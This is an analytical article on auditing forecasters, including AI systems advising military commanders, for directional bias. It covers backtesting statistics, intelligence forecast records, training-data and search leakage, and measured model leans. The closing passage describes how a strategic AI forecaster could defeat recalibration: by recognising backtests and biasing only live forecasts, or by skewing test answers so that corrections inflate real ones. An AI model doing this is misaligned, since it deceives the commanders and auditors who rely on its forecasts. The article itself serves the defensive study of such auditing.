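In the VaR example, A gains the same $10,000 on every quiet day. If the sample contains no exceedances, the differences don't vary, so the estimated standard error is zero and A's lead looks certain. If the forecasts change from day to day, the standard error is above zero but still much too small, because it leaves out the rare days that would hurt A. Coelho proves that in long samples, the probability that the test declares the less conservative forecaster better is at least about the probability of seeing no exceedance, whichever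 forecaster is really better. The problem remains even with a few exceedances in the sample. In the paper's simulation of 250 rounds, two forecasters had equal expected scores but 99% intervals of different widths. The test should have wrongly favoured each one 2.5% of the time. With normally distributed outcomes, it favoured the narrower intervals 12.0% of the time and the wider ones 0.3% of the time. With fat-tailed outcomes, the figures were 18.6% and zero.

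The error rate was more than double its intended level in every simulation with fewer than 25 expected misses. Two standard small-sample corrections barely helped, because they adjust the estimate of variation, but the problem comes from the lopsided pattern of many small gains and a few large losses. The bootstrap-t, a version that sets its cut-offs by resampling the data, kept the error rate at or below 3.6% in all but one simulation.

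The same thing can happen when an auditor compares AI warning systems with Brier scores. Suppose one system reports a 1% chance of attack each day and another correctly reports 3%. The first scores better by 0.0008 on a day without an attack and worse by 0.0392 on a day with one. There is a 22% chance of no attack in 50 days. The first system would then score better every day, and a Diebold–Mariano test would indicate that it is overwhelmingly superior.

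Coelho also tested real forecasts, using daily prices for seven stock indices from January 2000 to September 2026. Six common risk models forecast both VaR and expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed the VaR. The paper compared every pair of models in separate 250-day windows, then checked whether the winner of each significant comparison also had the better average score on all the remaining days.

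| | 97.5% forecasts | 99% forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Median exceedances in a window | 9 | 4 |
| Significant results that favoured the less conservative model | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Of these, contradicted by the remaining days | 18.4% | 21.1% |
| Results favouring the more conservative model, contradicted by the remaining days | 6.9% | 10.5% |

Most significant results were still right, so the test has some value. But a result in favour of the less conservative model was two to three times as likely to be wrong as one in favour of the more conservative model. The size of this gap is uncertain because the windows overlap across indices and share the same crises. When Coelho allowed for this by resampling whole years, the difference between 18.4% and 6.9% had a 95% interval of 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points. At the 99% level, the interval reached zero.

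Forecasts of how bad a disaster will be are harder to check than forecasts of whether it will happen. Coelho proves that, without assumptions about the distribution of losses, auditors can show that a less conservative forecast of expected shortfall is worse but never that it is better, because an enormous loss too rare to have appeared in the record, however long, could reverse the ranking. Testing even a single forecaster's expected shortfall takes years. In simulations in *On E-Backtesting* (2026) with fat-tailed returns and correct VaR forecasts, a betting test with an alarm threshold of 20 needed about 3,800 days, or 15 years of trading, for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% expected shortfall forecast that was 10% too low.

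### What carries over to military warning

Military auditors can copy several of these practices. A report on a warning system should state both how many forecasts the system made and how many events those forecasts implied. A thousand forecasts of 0.1% imply one event, which is too few to show whether the true rate is twice the forecast. Graded responses also make sense when the evidence is this weak. A commander could demand a second opinion on the system's advice after a moderately bad record, and stop using the system only after a very bad one.

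Just as trading desks keep a second count at 97.5%, a staff could also ask the system to forecast milder versions of a disaster, such as an attack that damages any vehicle in a convoy instead of one that destroys most of it. These happen more often, so the staff could detect bias sooner, although a system that forecasts milder events well may still forecast the worst ones badly.

Basel rules also stop banks from leaving out inconvenient days. If a bank can't calculate its profit or loss, or its VaR, for a day, the Basel Committee counts that day as an exception. A military version would need a gentler penalty, because so many forecasts never resolve that any system would fail if they all counted as failures. Some penalty for missing records would still discourage staff from discarding unfavourable ones.

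Banks have a further advantage when people act on a forecast. Traders change their positions during the day, so the bank's actual gain or loss differs from that of the portfolio the model assessed. The rules also require banks to calculate what they would have gained or lost if they had held every position unchanged. A commander who reroutes a convoy after a warning can't make a similar calculation, because nobody can look up whether the ambush would have happened on the original road.

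Failures that share a cause can distort both bank backtests and tests of AI forecasts. The Basel Committee noted that a sudden change in the markets could produce ten exceptions for the same reason, and that supervisors might treat these differently from ten separate failures. An enemy offensive could likewise produce ten attacks in a week that an AI system had rated unlikely. The Poisson calculation would count them as ten independent pieces of evidence, when they may reflect a single misjudgement.

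The largest difference is how often outcomes arrive. A bank gets a new, clear outcome every trading day, so even an event forecast at 1% each day is expected to happen nine times in 3.6 years. A staff that made one independent 1% forecast a week would need over 17 years to expect as many events.

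## How many usable outcomes military forecasting produces

Intelligence agencies and military staffs make forecasts constantly, but an auditor can use one only if somebody recorded a probability and later established what happened. Few organisations do both. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy and so do not know what biases their analysts have. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes a central office that grades a random sample of American intelligence reports each year against eight of the nine official standards for analysis. The office omits the one requiring accurate judgments because accuracy is hard to determine.

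### The Canadian record

The best public record of real forecasts comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that fifteen government analysts working on the Middle East and Africa made between March 2005 and December 2011. Barnes directed the analysts and, as Mandel explained in Policy Options, had given them a fixed scale for expressing uncertainty. An analyst chose one of nine values between 0 and 10 out of 10, then wrote the matching phrase in the report, such as "very unlikely" for 1 out of 10 or "almost certain" for 9 out of 10. Readers saw only the words, but internal versions of the reports kept the numbers. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later judged whether each event had happened. As a check, both coded the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of them.

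The forecasts were good, with about 94% on the correct side of 50%, and together they explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. Their main fault was underconfidence. Likely events happened more often than the analysts said, and unlikely events less often. The underconfidence was greater for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policy.

The average forecast was within 0.6 percentage points of the share of events that happened, so the forecasts showed almost no overall lean. This doesn't rule out a lean towards a particular policy, because the study pooled the forecasts without first restating them so that a higher probability always favoured the same course of action.

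Even with a director who wanted to keep score, most of the division's judgments were unusable:

| Judgments remaining | Number |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts by a single analyst, with complete data | 1,514 |

The final figure is about 220 forecasts a year. Losses were higher in a later extension of the research, which took its probabilities from the wording of the reports. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts but could code only 2,013, which were again well calibrated but underconfident.

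American records are much smaller. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, extracted 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found 144 checkable forecasts in ten publications. Two of the ten were declassified summaries of National Intelligence Estimates, the US intelligence community's most authoritative reports.

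Suppose p(1 − p) averages 0.15, as it would if every forecast were about 18% or 82%. By the sample-size formula, an audit of 144 independent forecasts could then reliably detect a bias of about 8 percentage points, and an audit of 99 could detect a bias of about 10. Lehner and colleagues did find signs of bias. At six of the seven levels of certainty they compared, events happened less often than the forecasts' wording implied. The typical gap was about ten percentage points.

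### Why a larger survey found overconfidence

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) reached a very different conclusion from Mandel and Barnes. Between 2015 and 2023, officials at four military colleges made 63,130 estimates of the chance that a statement was true. There were 1,894 officials, about three-quarters of them serving officers. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Most of the officials would have had better Brier scores if they had answered 50% to everything.

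Unlike the Canadian study, the survey asked mostly about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Only 2,546 of the answers were forecasts. The officials were even more overconfident in those forecasts, so the type of question probably doesn't explain the gap. The way they worked is a more likely reason. They answered 30 to 40 questions quickly and alone, on subjects they hadn't chosen. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions, consulted other experts, and had to defend each forecast to a manager. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this accountability made the analysts cautious.

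The choice of questions may also matter. Analysts choose what to forecast and can be vague when they are unsure, and the vaguest forecasts never entered the Canadian data. Officials taking a survey can't avoid hard questions this way, and if many of the answers are surprising, almost anyone will look overconfident. The two results are therefore compatible, because people's first guesses may be far too confident even if an organisation's reviewed forecasts are too cautious.

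Friedman also found a directional bias. For 280 questions, the survey randomly gave some officials one version and the rest its opposite. For example, some estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%, so officials overstated whichever possibility the question mentioned by about five percentage points on average. A staff that only asked its officers for the chance that its plan would succeed might get similar overestimates.

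### Vague forecasts and disputed outcomes

Many forecasts are worded too vaguely to check. In the Canadian study, 16% of unconditional forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Vague words can also mislead the people who act on them. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) cites General Gray, who helped assess the plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. Sixteen years later, he still regretted not having insisted on figures, because others had misunderstood what the Joint Chiefs meant by "fair".

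An auditor can estimate what vague words meant to readers. Lehner and colleagues asked five reviewers to put a number on each forecast and took the average. One National Intelligence Estimate said that outside actors were not likely to be a major driver of violence in Iraq, and the reviewers' figures ranged from 70% to 85%. But the wording also made the outcome hard to judge. Of two experts who looked back at what had happened, one said the forecast was definitely wrong, and the other could not answer. Some outcomes are never known. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) note in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that it is usually impossible to verify an estimate of a foreign leader's preferences or state of mind.

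Dropping disputed cases makes the sample smaller, but settling them unfairly is worse because it can hide a bias. Suppose a system reports a 62% chance of success for operations that succeed 57% of the time. If officers record one failure in eight as a success, the recorded success rate rises to 62.4%, and the system looks unbiased. Collecting more outcomes would not help, because the same error would affect them. Whoever judges the outcomes should therefore have no stake in the operation and should not see the forecast.

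Long horizons further reduce the number of usable outcomes. In 1951, according to Riehle, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. It judged 25 correct, three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect". The committee admitted that it had sometimes worded its judgments equivocally. It also noted that it had completely missed the Berlin blockade and North Korea's attack on the South. An audit of forecasts would not count such omissions, because there would be no forecast to score.

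Auditors can also be misled if they test forecasts before the deadlines pass. Suppose a system correctly gives 100 places a 30% chance of an attack within a year, and attacks are equally likely in either half of the year. After six months, about 15 attacks have happened, and the other 85 forecasts are still open. An auditor who tested only the resolved forecasts would find that an attack had happened in every case and conclude that the system badly understated the threat. An auditor can avoid this by leaving out every forecast whose deadline has not passed, even if the event has already happened.

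Secrecy affects outsiders most. Ikani (2025) writes in *Beyond the Binary* that intelligence successes are less visible than failures and often remain classified, so a public record may overrepresent failures. An auditor with security clearance can avoid this problem, but the company that built a forecasting system may never learn how its forecasts turned out.

Asking clear questions would not by itself produce many outcomes. Hypermind, a prediction market company, depends on questions with definite answers, yet Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, counts 1,141 resolved markets over twelve years, or about 95 a year.

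### Options not taken

Mandel and Barnes also set aside the 15% of judgments that were conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Advice to commanders usually takes this form. A system's forecast that an assault has a 62% chance of success applies only if the commander orders the assault. If the system compares four courses of action and the commander picks one, the forecasts for the other three never resolve.

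The operations that do go ahead may also be a misleading sample. If the commander decides only by whether the reported probability is at least 60%, an audit of the approved operations is still fair, although it doesn't cover forecasts below 60%. The sample becomes misleading when people also use information that the system lacks. Suppose the system reports 62% for a set of operations whose true probabilities average 57%. Local officers recognise that a third of them have only a 45% chance of success, and cancel those. The remaining operations average a 63% chance, so they succeed slightly more often than forecast, which hides the system's five-point overstatement across the full set.

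Selection can also make an unbiased system look biased. Suppose a commander has two plans that both have a 57% chance of success, and the system reports either 52% or 62% for each at random, so its errors average zero. The commander chooses the plan with the higher figure, which averages 59.5%. The forecasts for plans that go ahead are therefore inflated by an average of 2.5 points, but this results from random error combined with the commander's choice, not from a bias toward action in the system.

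An auditor can reduce both problems by logging the forecasts for every option and the reason for each choice. The log will show how far the approved operations differ from the rest, but not what would have happened under the rejected plans.

### Warnings that prevent the event

A forecast of an attack may lead a commander to reinforce a position, and the attackers may then call it off. Intelligence analysts call this the paradox of warning. Ikani quotes an earlier writer's remark that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms".

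Even a small effect of this kind can distort an audit. Suppose a system correctly reports a 30% chance of attack, and the response to its warnings prevents one in six attacks. Attacks then follow 25% of the warnings, and the system appears to exaggerate the threat by five percentage points. If it had reported 25% when 30% was correct, the same response would have made it look calibrated.

Lehner and colleagues accept that the paradox is possible but reject it as a reason not to collect data. They propose sorting forecasts into those that clearly affected events, those that may have, and those that clearly did not, and then comparing accuracy across the groups. People who don't know how the forecasts turned out should do the sorting. Their own results showed no sign of the paradox. However, eight of the ten publications they studied came from the private firms Jane's and Stratfor, whose yearly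 outlooks on countries such as Sudan probably prompted little military action. A warning that goes straight to a commander is much more likely to change what happens.

In the proposed comparison, warnings that lead to action may concern different threats from those that don't, so a difference in accuracy between the two groups could have other causes. Also, if commanders act on nearly every serious warning, there will be very few serious warnings without action to compare with the rest.

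### Outcomes that share a cause

Even clear outcomes carry less information when they share a cause, as ten attacks in a single enemy offensive do.

Suppose forecasts come in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between any two residuals in the same group and none between groups. If each residual has variance v, the variance of a group's total is

m·v + m(m − 1)·ρ·v = m·v·(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For independent outcomes it would be m·v. Correlation therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and n forecasts carry as much information about the average bias as a smaller number of independent ones. This is the effective number of outcomes:

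n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 1,514 Canadian forecasts came in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.2, the effective number would be 1,514/2.8, or about 540. With an average p(1 − p) of 0.15, an audit could then reliably detect a bias of about 4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if the outcomes were independent. If the auditor ignored the correlation, the residual test's false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 16%.

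The group size and the correlation are both assumptions. The group size has some support, because Mandel (2009), in *Canadian Perspectives*, reported that an early batch of 649 predictions from the same division came from 51 memoranda, or about 13 each. But several memoranda may concern the same war, which would make the true groups larger. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, and the next table shows how much the results depend on it.

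| Correlation within groups of 10 | Effective number of outcomes | Smallest bias an audit can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,514 | 2.5 points |
| 0.05 | 1,040 | 3.0 points |
| 0.2 | 540 | 4.1 points |
| 0.5 | 275 | 5.8 points |
| 1 | 151 | 7.8 points |

With groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is only about 220.

Residuals are likely to be more correlated in an audit for directional bias than in an ordinary study of accuracy, because the auditor restates the questions so that a "yes" always favours the same course of action. A surprise enemy offensive would then move most of the residuals in the same direction.

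Forecasting tournaments are an extreme case. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about only 199 events. All the forecasts of one event share its outcome, so ρ is 1 and the effective number can't exceed 199. An auditor could detect a shared bias of a quarter of a point if the 150,000 forecasts were independent, but the smallest bias detectable with 199 outcomes is about 7 points. The extra forecasts are still useful for comparing forecasters. Similarly, asking an AI system the same question a thousand times would show how consistent it is but add no outcomes.

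The forecasts that matter most to a commander are far fewer. If a staff collected 30 independent outcomes of high-stakes forecasts, also with an average p(1 − p) of 0.15, the smallest bias it could reliably detect would be about 18 points, more than three times the bias in the commander's example.

### Using routine forecasts to judge important ones

A system that makes 30 important forecasts may also make thousands of routine ones, such as when a convoy will arrive or whether an airfield will be open. The routine forecasts resolve quickly and clearly. If the system has the same bias in both kinds of forecast, the routine outcomes can reveal it, and the shortage of important outcomes matters much less.

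An auditor can use routine forecasts to estimate bias in important ones only if the same version of the system produces both and whatever causes the bias affects both. Exaggerated reports of combat success in the training data might distort forecasts of assaults but not of convoy arrivals. The auditor also has to know whether the bias is a constant number of percentage points or a constant shift in log-odds, because routine events may have very different probabilities from important ones. Finally, a question's importance must not change how the system answers it, or how people choose, record and respond to the outcomes.

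Some evidence suggests that biases carry over. Friedman found that all nineteen groups of officials were overconfident, about both facts and forecasts, whether they answered in numbers or words. But every question in that survey had low stakes. In the Canadian data, where the stakes varied, the median underconfidence was 7.1 points for more important forecasts and 4.4 for less important ones. The difference was in confidence, not direction, but it shows that importance can change even honest forecasts.

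Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest rating the priority of each estimate in advance, so that auditors can check whether accuracy holds up on the most important questions. This check also requires enough important outcomes. With 30 important outcomes and an effective number of 540 routine ones, the smallest difference in bias that an auditor could reliably detect is again about 18 points. Adding routine outcomes hardly lowers that figure, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 30 important ones.

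A staff that relies on routine forecasts is therefore largely assuming that the bias carries over. It can at least state how strong the assumption is. Suppose experience with similar systems suggests that the difference between the two biases has an average of zero and a standard deviation of three percentage points. With τ for that standard deviation and n for the effective number of routine outcomes, the routine forecasts are worth about

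0.15 / (τ² + 0.15/n)

important ones. For 540 routine outcomes this is about 127, a large gain over 30. But however many routine outcomes the staff collects, they can never be worth more than 0.15/τ², or about 167. If the standard deviation is six points, the limit falls to about 42. And if a system deliberately confined its bias to important cases, its routine forecasts would reveal nothing about that bias.

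## Testing an AI forecaster on past events

A military staff may see only a few dozen of its important forecasts resolve, but it can ask an AI system thousands of questions about past events in an afternoon. A human analyst would tire and would remember many of the outcomes. With 10,000 independent questions near 50%, an audit could reliably detect a bias as small as 1.2 percentage points, so testing an AI on past events seems to solve the shortage of outcomes.

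In a bank backtest, the bank makes each forecast before the trading day begins. An AI system tested on past events makes its forecasts after the outcomes have occurred, so the auditor has to ensure that it uses only information available beforehand. Most problems with these tests come from failing to do so.

### The procedure

An auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a past date and a set of questions that people could have asked then and whose outcomes are now clear.
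2. Limit the system to information from before that date, for example by giving it old news articles.
3. Ask for a probability, usually several times, and average the answers.
4. Subtract the probabilities from the outcomes and run the residual test.

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) followed the first three steps with twelve language models and 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions came from the second half of 2024, after the models' training data ended. A news service supplied up to 30 article summaries for each question, and each model answered each question five times. For 130 of the questions, Lu gathered the news on the day the question opened, so that later edits to the articles could not affect the test. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135. Lu measured accuracy, but an auditor could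 use the same answers to look for directional bias.

### Answers learned in training

A language model's training text may include reports of the events in the backtest, so the model may remember an outcome instead of forecasting it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) treats partial memory as moving a forecast some of the way from what the model would have predicted without the memory to the actual outcome. If the forecast moves halfway, its Brier score falls by 75%, so even a faint memory can make a model look very skilled.

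Remembering outcomes also hides directional bias, because it pulls forecasts toward what happened. If every forecast moves halfway to its outcome, every residual halves, and a five-point bias looks like 2.5 points. Memory can also make an unbiased model look biased, because news reports cover events that happened more than events that didn't. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcomes would give each of 100 events a 30% chance, and 30 of them happen. If the model remembers 15 of those 30 and reports 100% for them, its average forecast rises to 40.5%, and it appears to overstate probabilities by 10.5 points.

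The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore whatever it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. The models scored much better on 201 questions whose answers all of them could have seen in training than on 276 whose answers none of them could have seen. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap overall, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, the category closest to military forecasting.

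Models trained for step-by-step reasoning had larger gaps than the others, but 98.8% of their written explanations didn't refer to later events, so an auditor reading them would have seen almost no sign of a leak. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) says such instructions fail because models can't judge when a piece of their knowledge dates from. It proposes splitting a model's explanation into separate claims, dating each one, and basing the forecast only on claims that date from before the forecast. This is stricter than an instruction, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model can use knowledge it never states.

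### Events after the training data ends

It is safer to ask only about events after the model's cutoff, the date its training data ends, but published cutoffs are not always reliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a mid-November meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. It may have guessed, since press reports in October had discussed a visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. A staff that used only events after release would begin with very few questions if it also had to adopt new models within 30 days of release, as the Pentagon's strategy requires.

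Auditors often look for leaked answers by checking whether a model scores better on questions that resolved before its training cutoff than on those that resolved after it. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, then compared the older questions with the newer ones. Four did better on the older questions and would have failed the usual check, although they could not have memorised any answers. Models have more background information about events soon after their cutoff, and this advantage fades gradually. Zhang and Stadie prove that distinguishing it from memorisation requires some outside reference, however many scores are available.

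Zhang and Stadie offer two reference points for detecting memorised answers. If the auditor knows the model's training cutoff, a sudden drop in accuracy at that date indicates memorisation, because legitimate knowledge should fade smoothly. Alternatively, the auditor can compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. Zhang and Stadie planted answers in a model's training data and detected them with both methods. In leading commercial models, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check.

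### Leaks through search tools

Many AI forecasters search the web before they answer, and auditors usually restrict the search to pages dated before the question opened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these date filters on about 390 resolved questions. At least one retrieved page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

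One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. A search limited to pages from before November 2021 returned a missile database that dated from 2017 but included launches up to 2023. Another question was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war, which suggested the answer. On 93 questions from 2025, the model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 with pages that had no such leaks, barely better than answering 50% every time. With pages that contained strong clues or the answer itself, it scored 0.108.

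Search rankings can also reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system with four defences: a date filter, a second model that looks for leaks, date limits on other tools, and a block on websites that announce outcomes. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching only copies of web pages saved at the time. A military staff could use its own archive of intelligence reports in the same way, if nobody has revised them since.

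### Questions unlike live military cases

The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2025 backtest that includes the question of whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. A model can infer this from the current year.

In one widely used set of questions, Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% had resolved early. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, and it could enter the set only because the war had already begun. If all these questions resolved as "yes" and an unbiased forecaster had given them an average probability of 50%, they alone would make its forecasts look 1.9 percentage points too low on average. Questions written afterwards from news reports can also be too specific for anyone to have asked in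 advance. Paleka and colleagues judged this true of over 90% of the questions in one such set, including one about whether police would find a body in a bin on a particular block in Detroit.

Advice to commanders is also usually a conditional forecast of what will happen if they give a particular order. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasting among the abilities researchers still have to test.

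Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, came closer to live conditions by studying the start of this year's war with Iran, which broke out after the models' training data ended. At 11 points between 27 February and 6 March, they gave several models the news published up to then and asked 42 questions in total, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The models' reasoning was more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics. Before the first strikes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers indicated that the scale of the American deployment had made diplomacy alone unrealistic, while those from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to the talks in Geneva.

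The study was designed to examine reasoning, and its questions could not support an audit for bias. Even if its 42 outcomes were independent, with probabilities near 50%, an audit would reliably detect only a bias of 19 percentage points or more. The outcomes all concerned one war, and if their residuals had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide less information than five independent outcomes. Some outcomes were also provisional, because the researchers recorded an event as not having happened if it had not happened by the time they wrote, at least a week later. They warned that it might still happen. In an audit, that rule would make forecasts of escalation look too high.

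### Biases that researchers have measured

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models on 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. All three overstated the chance of "yes": Claude Sonnet by 7.1 percentage points, GPT-4o by 11.8 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14.0. With that many independent questions, the margin of error is about three or four points, so chance is unlikely to explain these errors.

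Leaked answers are harder to rule out. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models answered them correctly with extreme confidence. Spiro argues that leaks make the measured leans too small, but this holds only if the models remember that an event didn't happen about as well as they remember that one did. If they mostly remember events that happened, leaks could have produced part of the lean.

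The models' errors also had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro interprets as three systems acting almost like one. This figure overstates how similar the models' mistakes are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and chance affects the outcome equally for every model. If two forecasters made independent mistakes in estimating the true probability q, each with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.94 if q(1 − q) averaged 0.15.

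All three models lean in the same direction, which is better evidence of a common bias. This matters to an auditor who uses one model to check another, because GPT-4o would seem to overstate by about one point instead of twelve when compared with the average of the other two models.

Newer models aren't all biased in the same direction. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%, and a model's score is their total minus 100%. If a model gives success 70% and failure 40%, its score is +10 points. Cho and Koshiyama call a negative score pessimism.

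| Model | Score (points) |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 |

Fourteen of the 16 models had positive scores, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimism. But a total above 100% shows only that a model overstates whichever possibility the question mentions. GPT-5.4's answers totaled 110%, as did those of the military officials Friedman surveyed. If the excess is split equally between the two answers, GPT-5.4 overstates each by five points, the same as the lean in the commander's example.

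Two studies of yes-or-no answers also found large differences between models. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 leaned towards "yes", DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced, and the other three, including GPT-4o, leaned towards "no". GPT-4o had leaned towards "yes" on Spiro's questions, so a model's lean on one kind of question may not predict its lean on another.

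In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o whether deaths in a conflict would rise more than 30% above their recent level within a month. The models received only the country's name and the dates. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from countries that get little English-language news coverage relative to the amount of violence, but escalation occurred in only 25% of them. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from heavily covered countries, missing five escalations.

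Llama's answers are clearly biased, but GPT-4o's may not be. Escalation happened in only 4% of the heavily covered cases, so a calibrated forecaster who had to answer yes or no would also have said no, as GPT-4o did. A simple statistical model that used recent violence and ignored the country did better overall than either language model. Giving the language models recent counts of conflict events made their overall results worse. Since they relied heavily on the country's name, an auditor could learn more by swapping countries in a scenario.

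### What the newest benchmarks measure

The latest AI forecasters are much more accurate than the models Spiro tested. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. ForecastBench includes questions based on conflict data. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Wilson (2026) reports live tournament results in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant.

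These results measure accuracy, and an accurate system can still be biased, since a bias of five percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the Brier score. Some of the accuracy may come from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August had clearly beaten the market prices that the benchmark supplied. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the comparison. A staff planning a secret operation has no market price to give the system, so the system's forecasts may be less accurate there than on the benchmark.

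### Why a lean does not show intent

Ordinary models produce biased forecasts for reasons unrelated to any attempt to influence people. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model into a helpful assistant. Post-training lowered the scores of all five Qwen models and raised those of all four Llama models. Developers probably didn't intend either effect. Nemkova's results suggest that uneven news coverage can also distort forecasts.

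An auditor who finds a lean therefore can't conclude that it is deliberate. Halving the scores of Cho and Koshiyama's 16 models gives leans that average 3.7 points, with a standard deviation of 3.2. Suppose honest systems' leans are normally distributed with that mean and standard deviation, and a strategic system adds five points to the lean it would otherwise have. If one system in 100 is strategic, a lean of 8.7 points raises the probability that a system is strategic from 1% to only about 3%.

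An auditor who tolerates honest error can also miss deliberate bias. In the same example, an auditor who wants to accuse at most 5% of honest systems has to allow leans of up to nine points. The strategic system would exceed that limit only 47% of the time, even if the auditor could measure every lean exactly. More outcomes would not raise this rate, because the uncertainty comes from the differences between honest systems.

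### Whether recalibration solves the problem

Staff could try to correct a bias without knowing its cause. Recalibration adjusts new forecasts for past errors, for example by subtracting five points from each. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots in its tournaments recalibrate their forecasts. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that earlier researchers could often remove models' preferences for particular answers in a similar way. Warning a model about its bias is less effective. When Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to compensate, the warning offset only about a third of its score.

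Recalibration can remove a stable lean, whether accidental or deliberate, but the correction is only as precise as the estimate of the lean. With 618 outcomes near 50%, the margin of error is about four points either way. The lean also has to be the same in use as in the test, so a new version of the model would need a new estimate. Subtracting 12 points from all of GPT-4o's forecasts because of Spiro's results could make its forecasts of scientific advances worse, since those already lean towards "no".

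A strategic forecaster could defeat the correction by adding to its reports the number of points that the correction subtracts. If it could recognise backtests, it could answer them honestly and bias only its live forecasts. It could also understate the chance of success by five points in the backtest, so that the staff would add five points to every live forecast.

### When a model recognises the test

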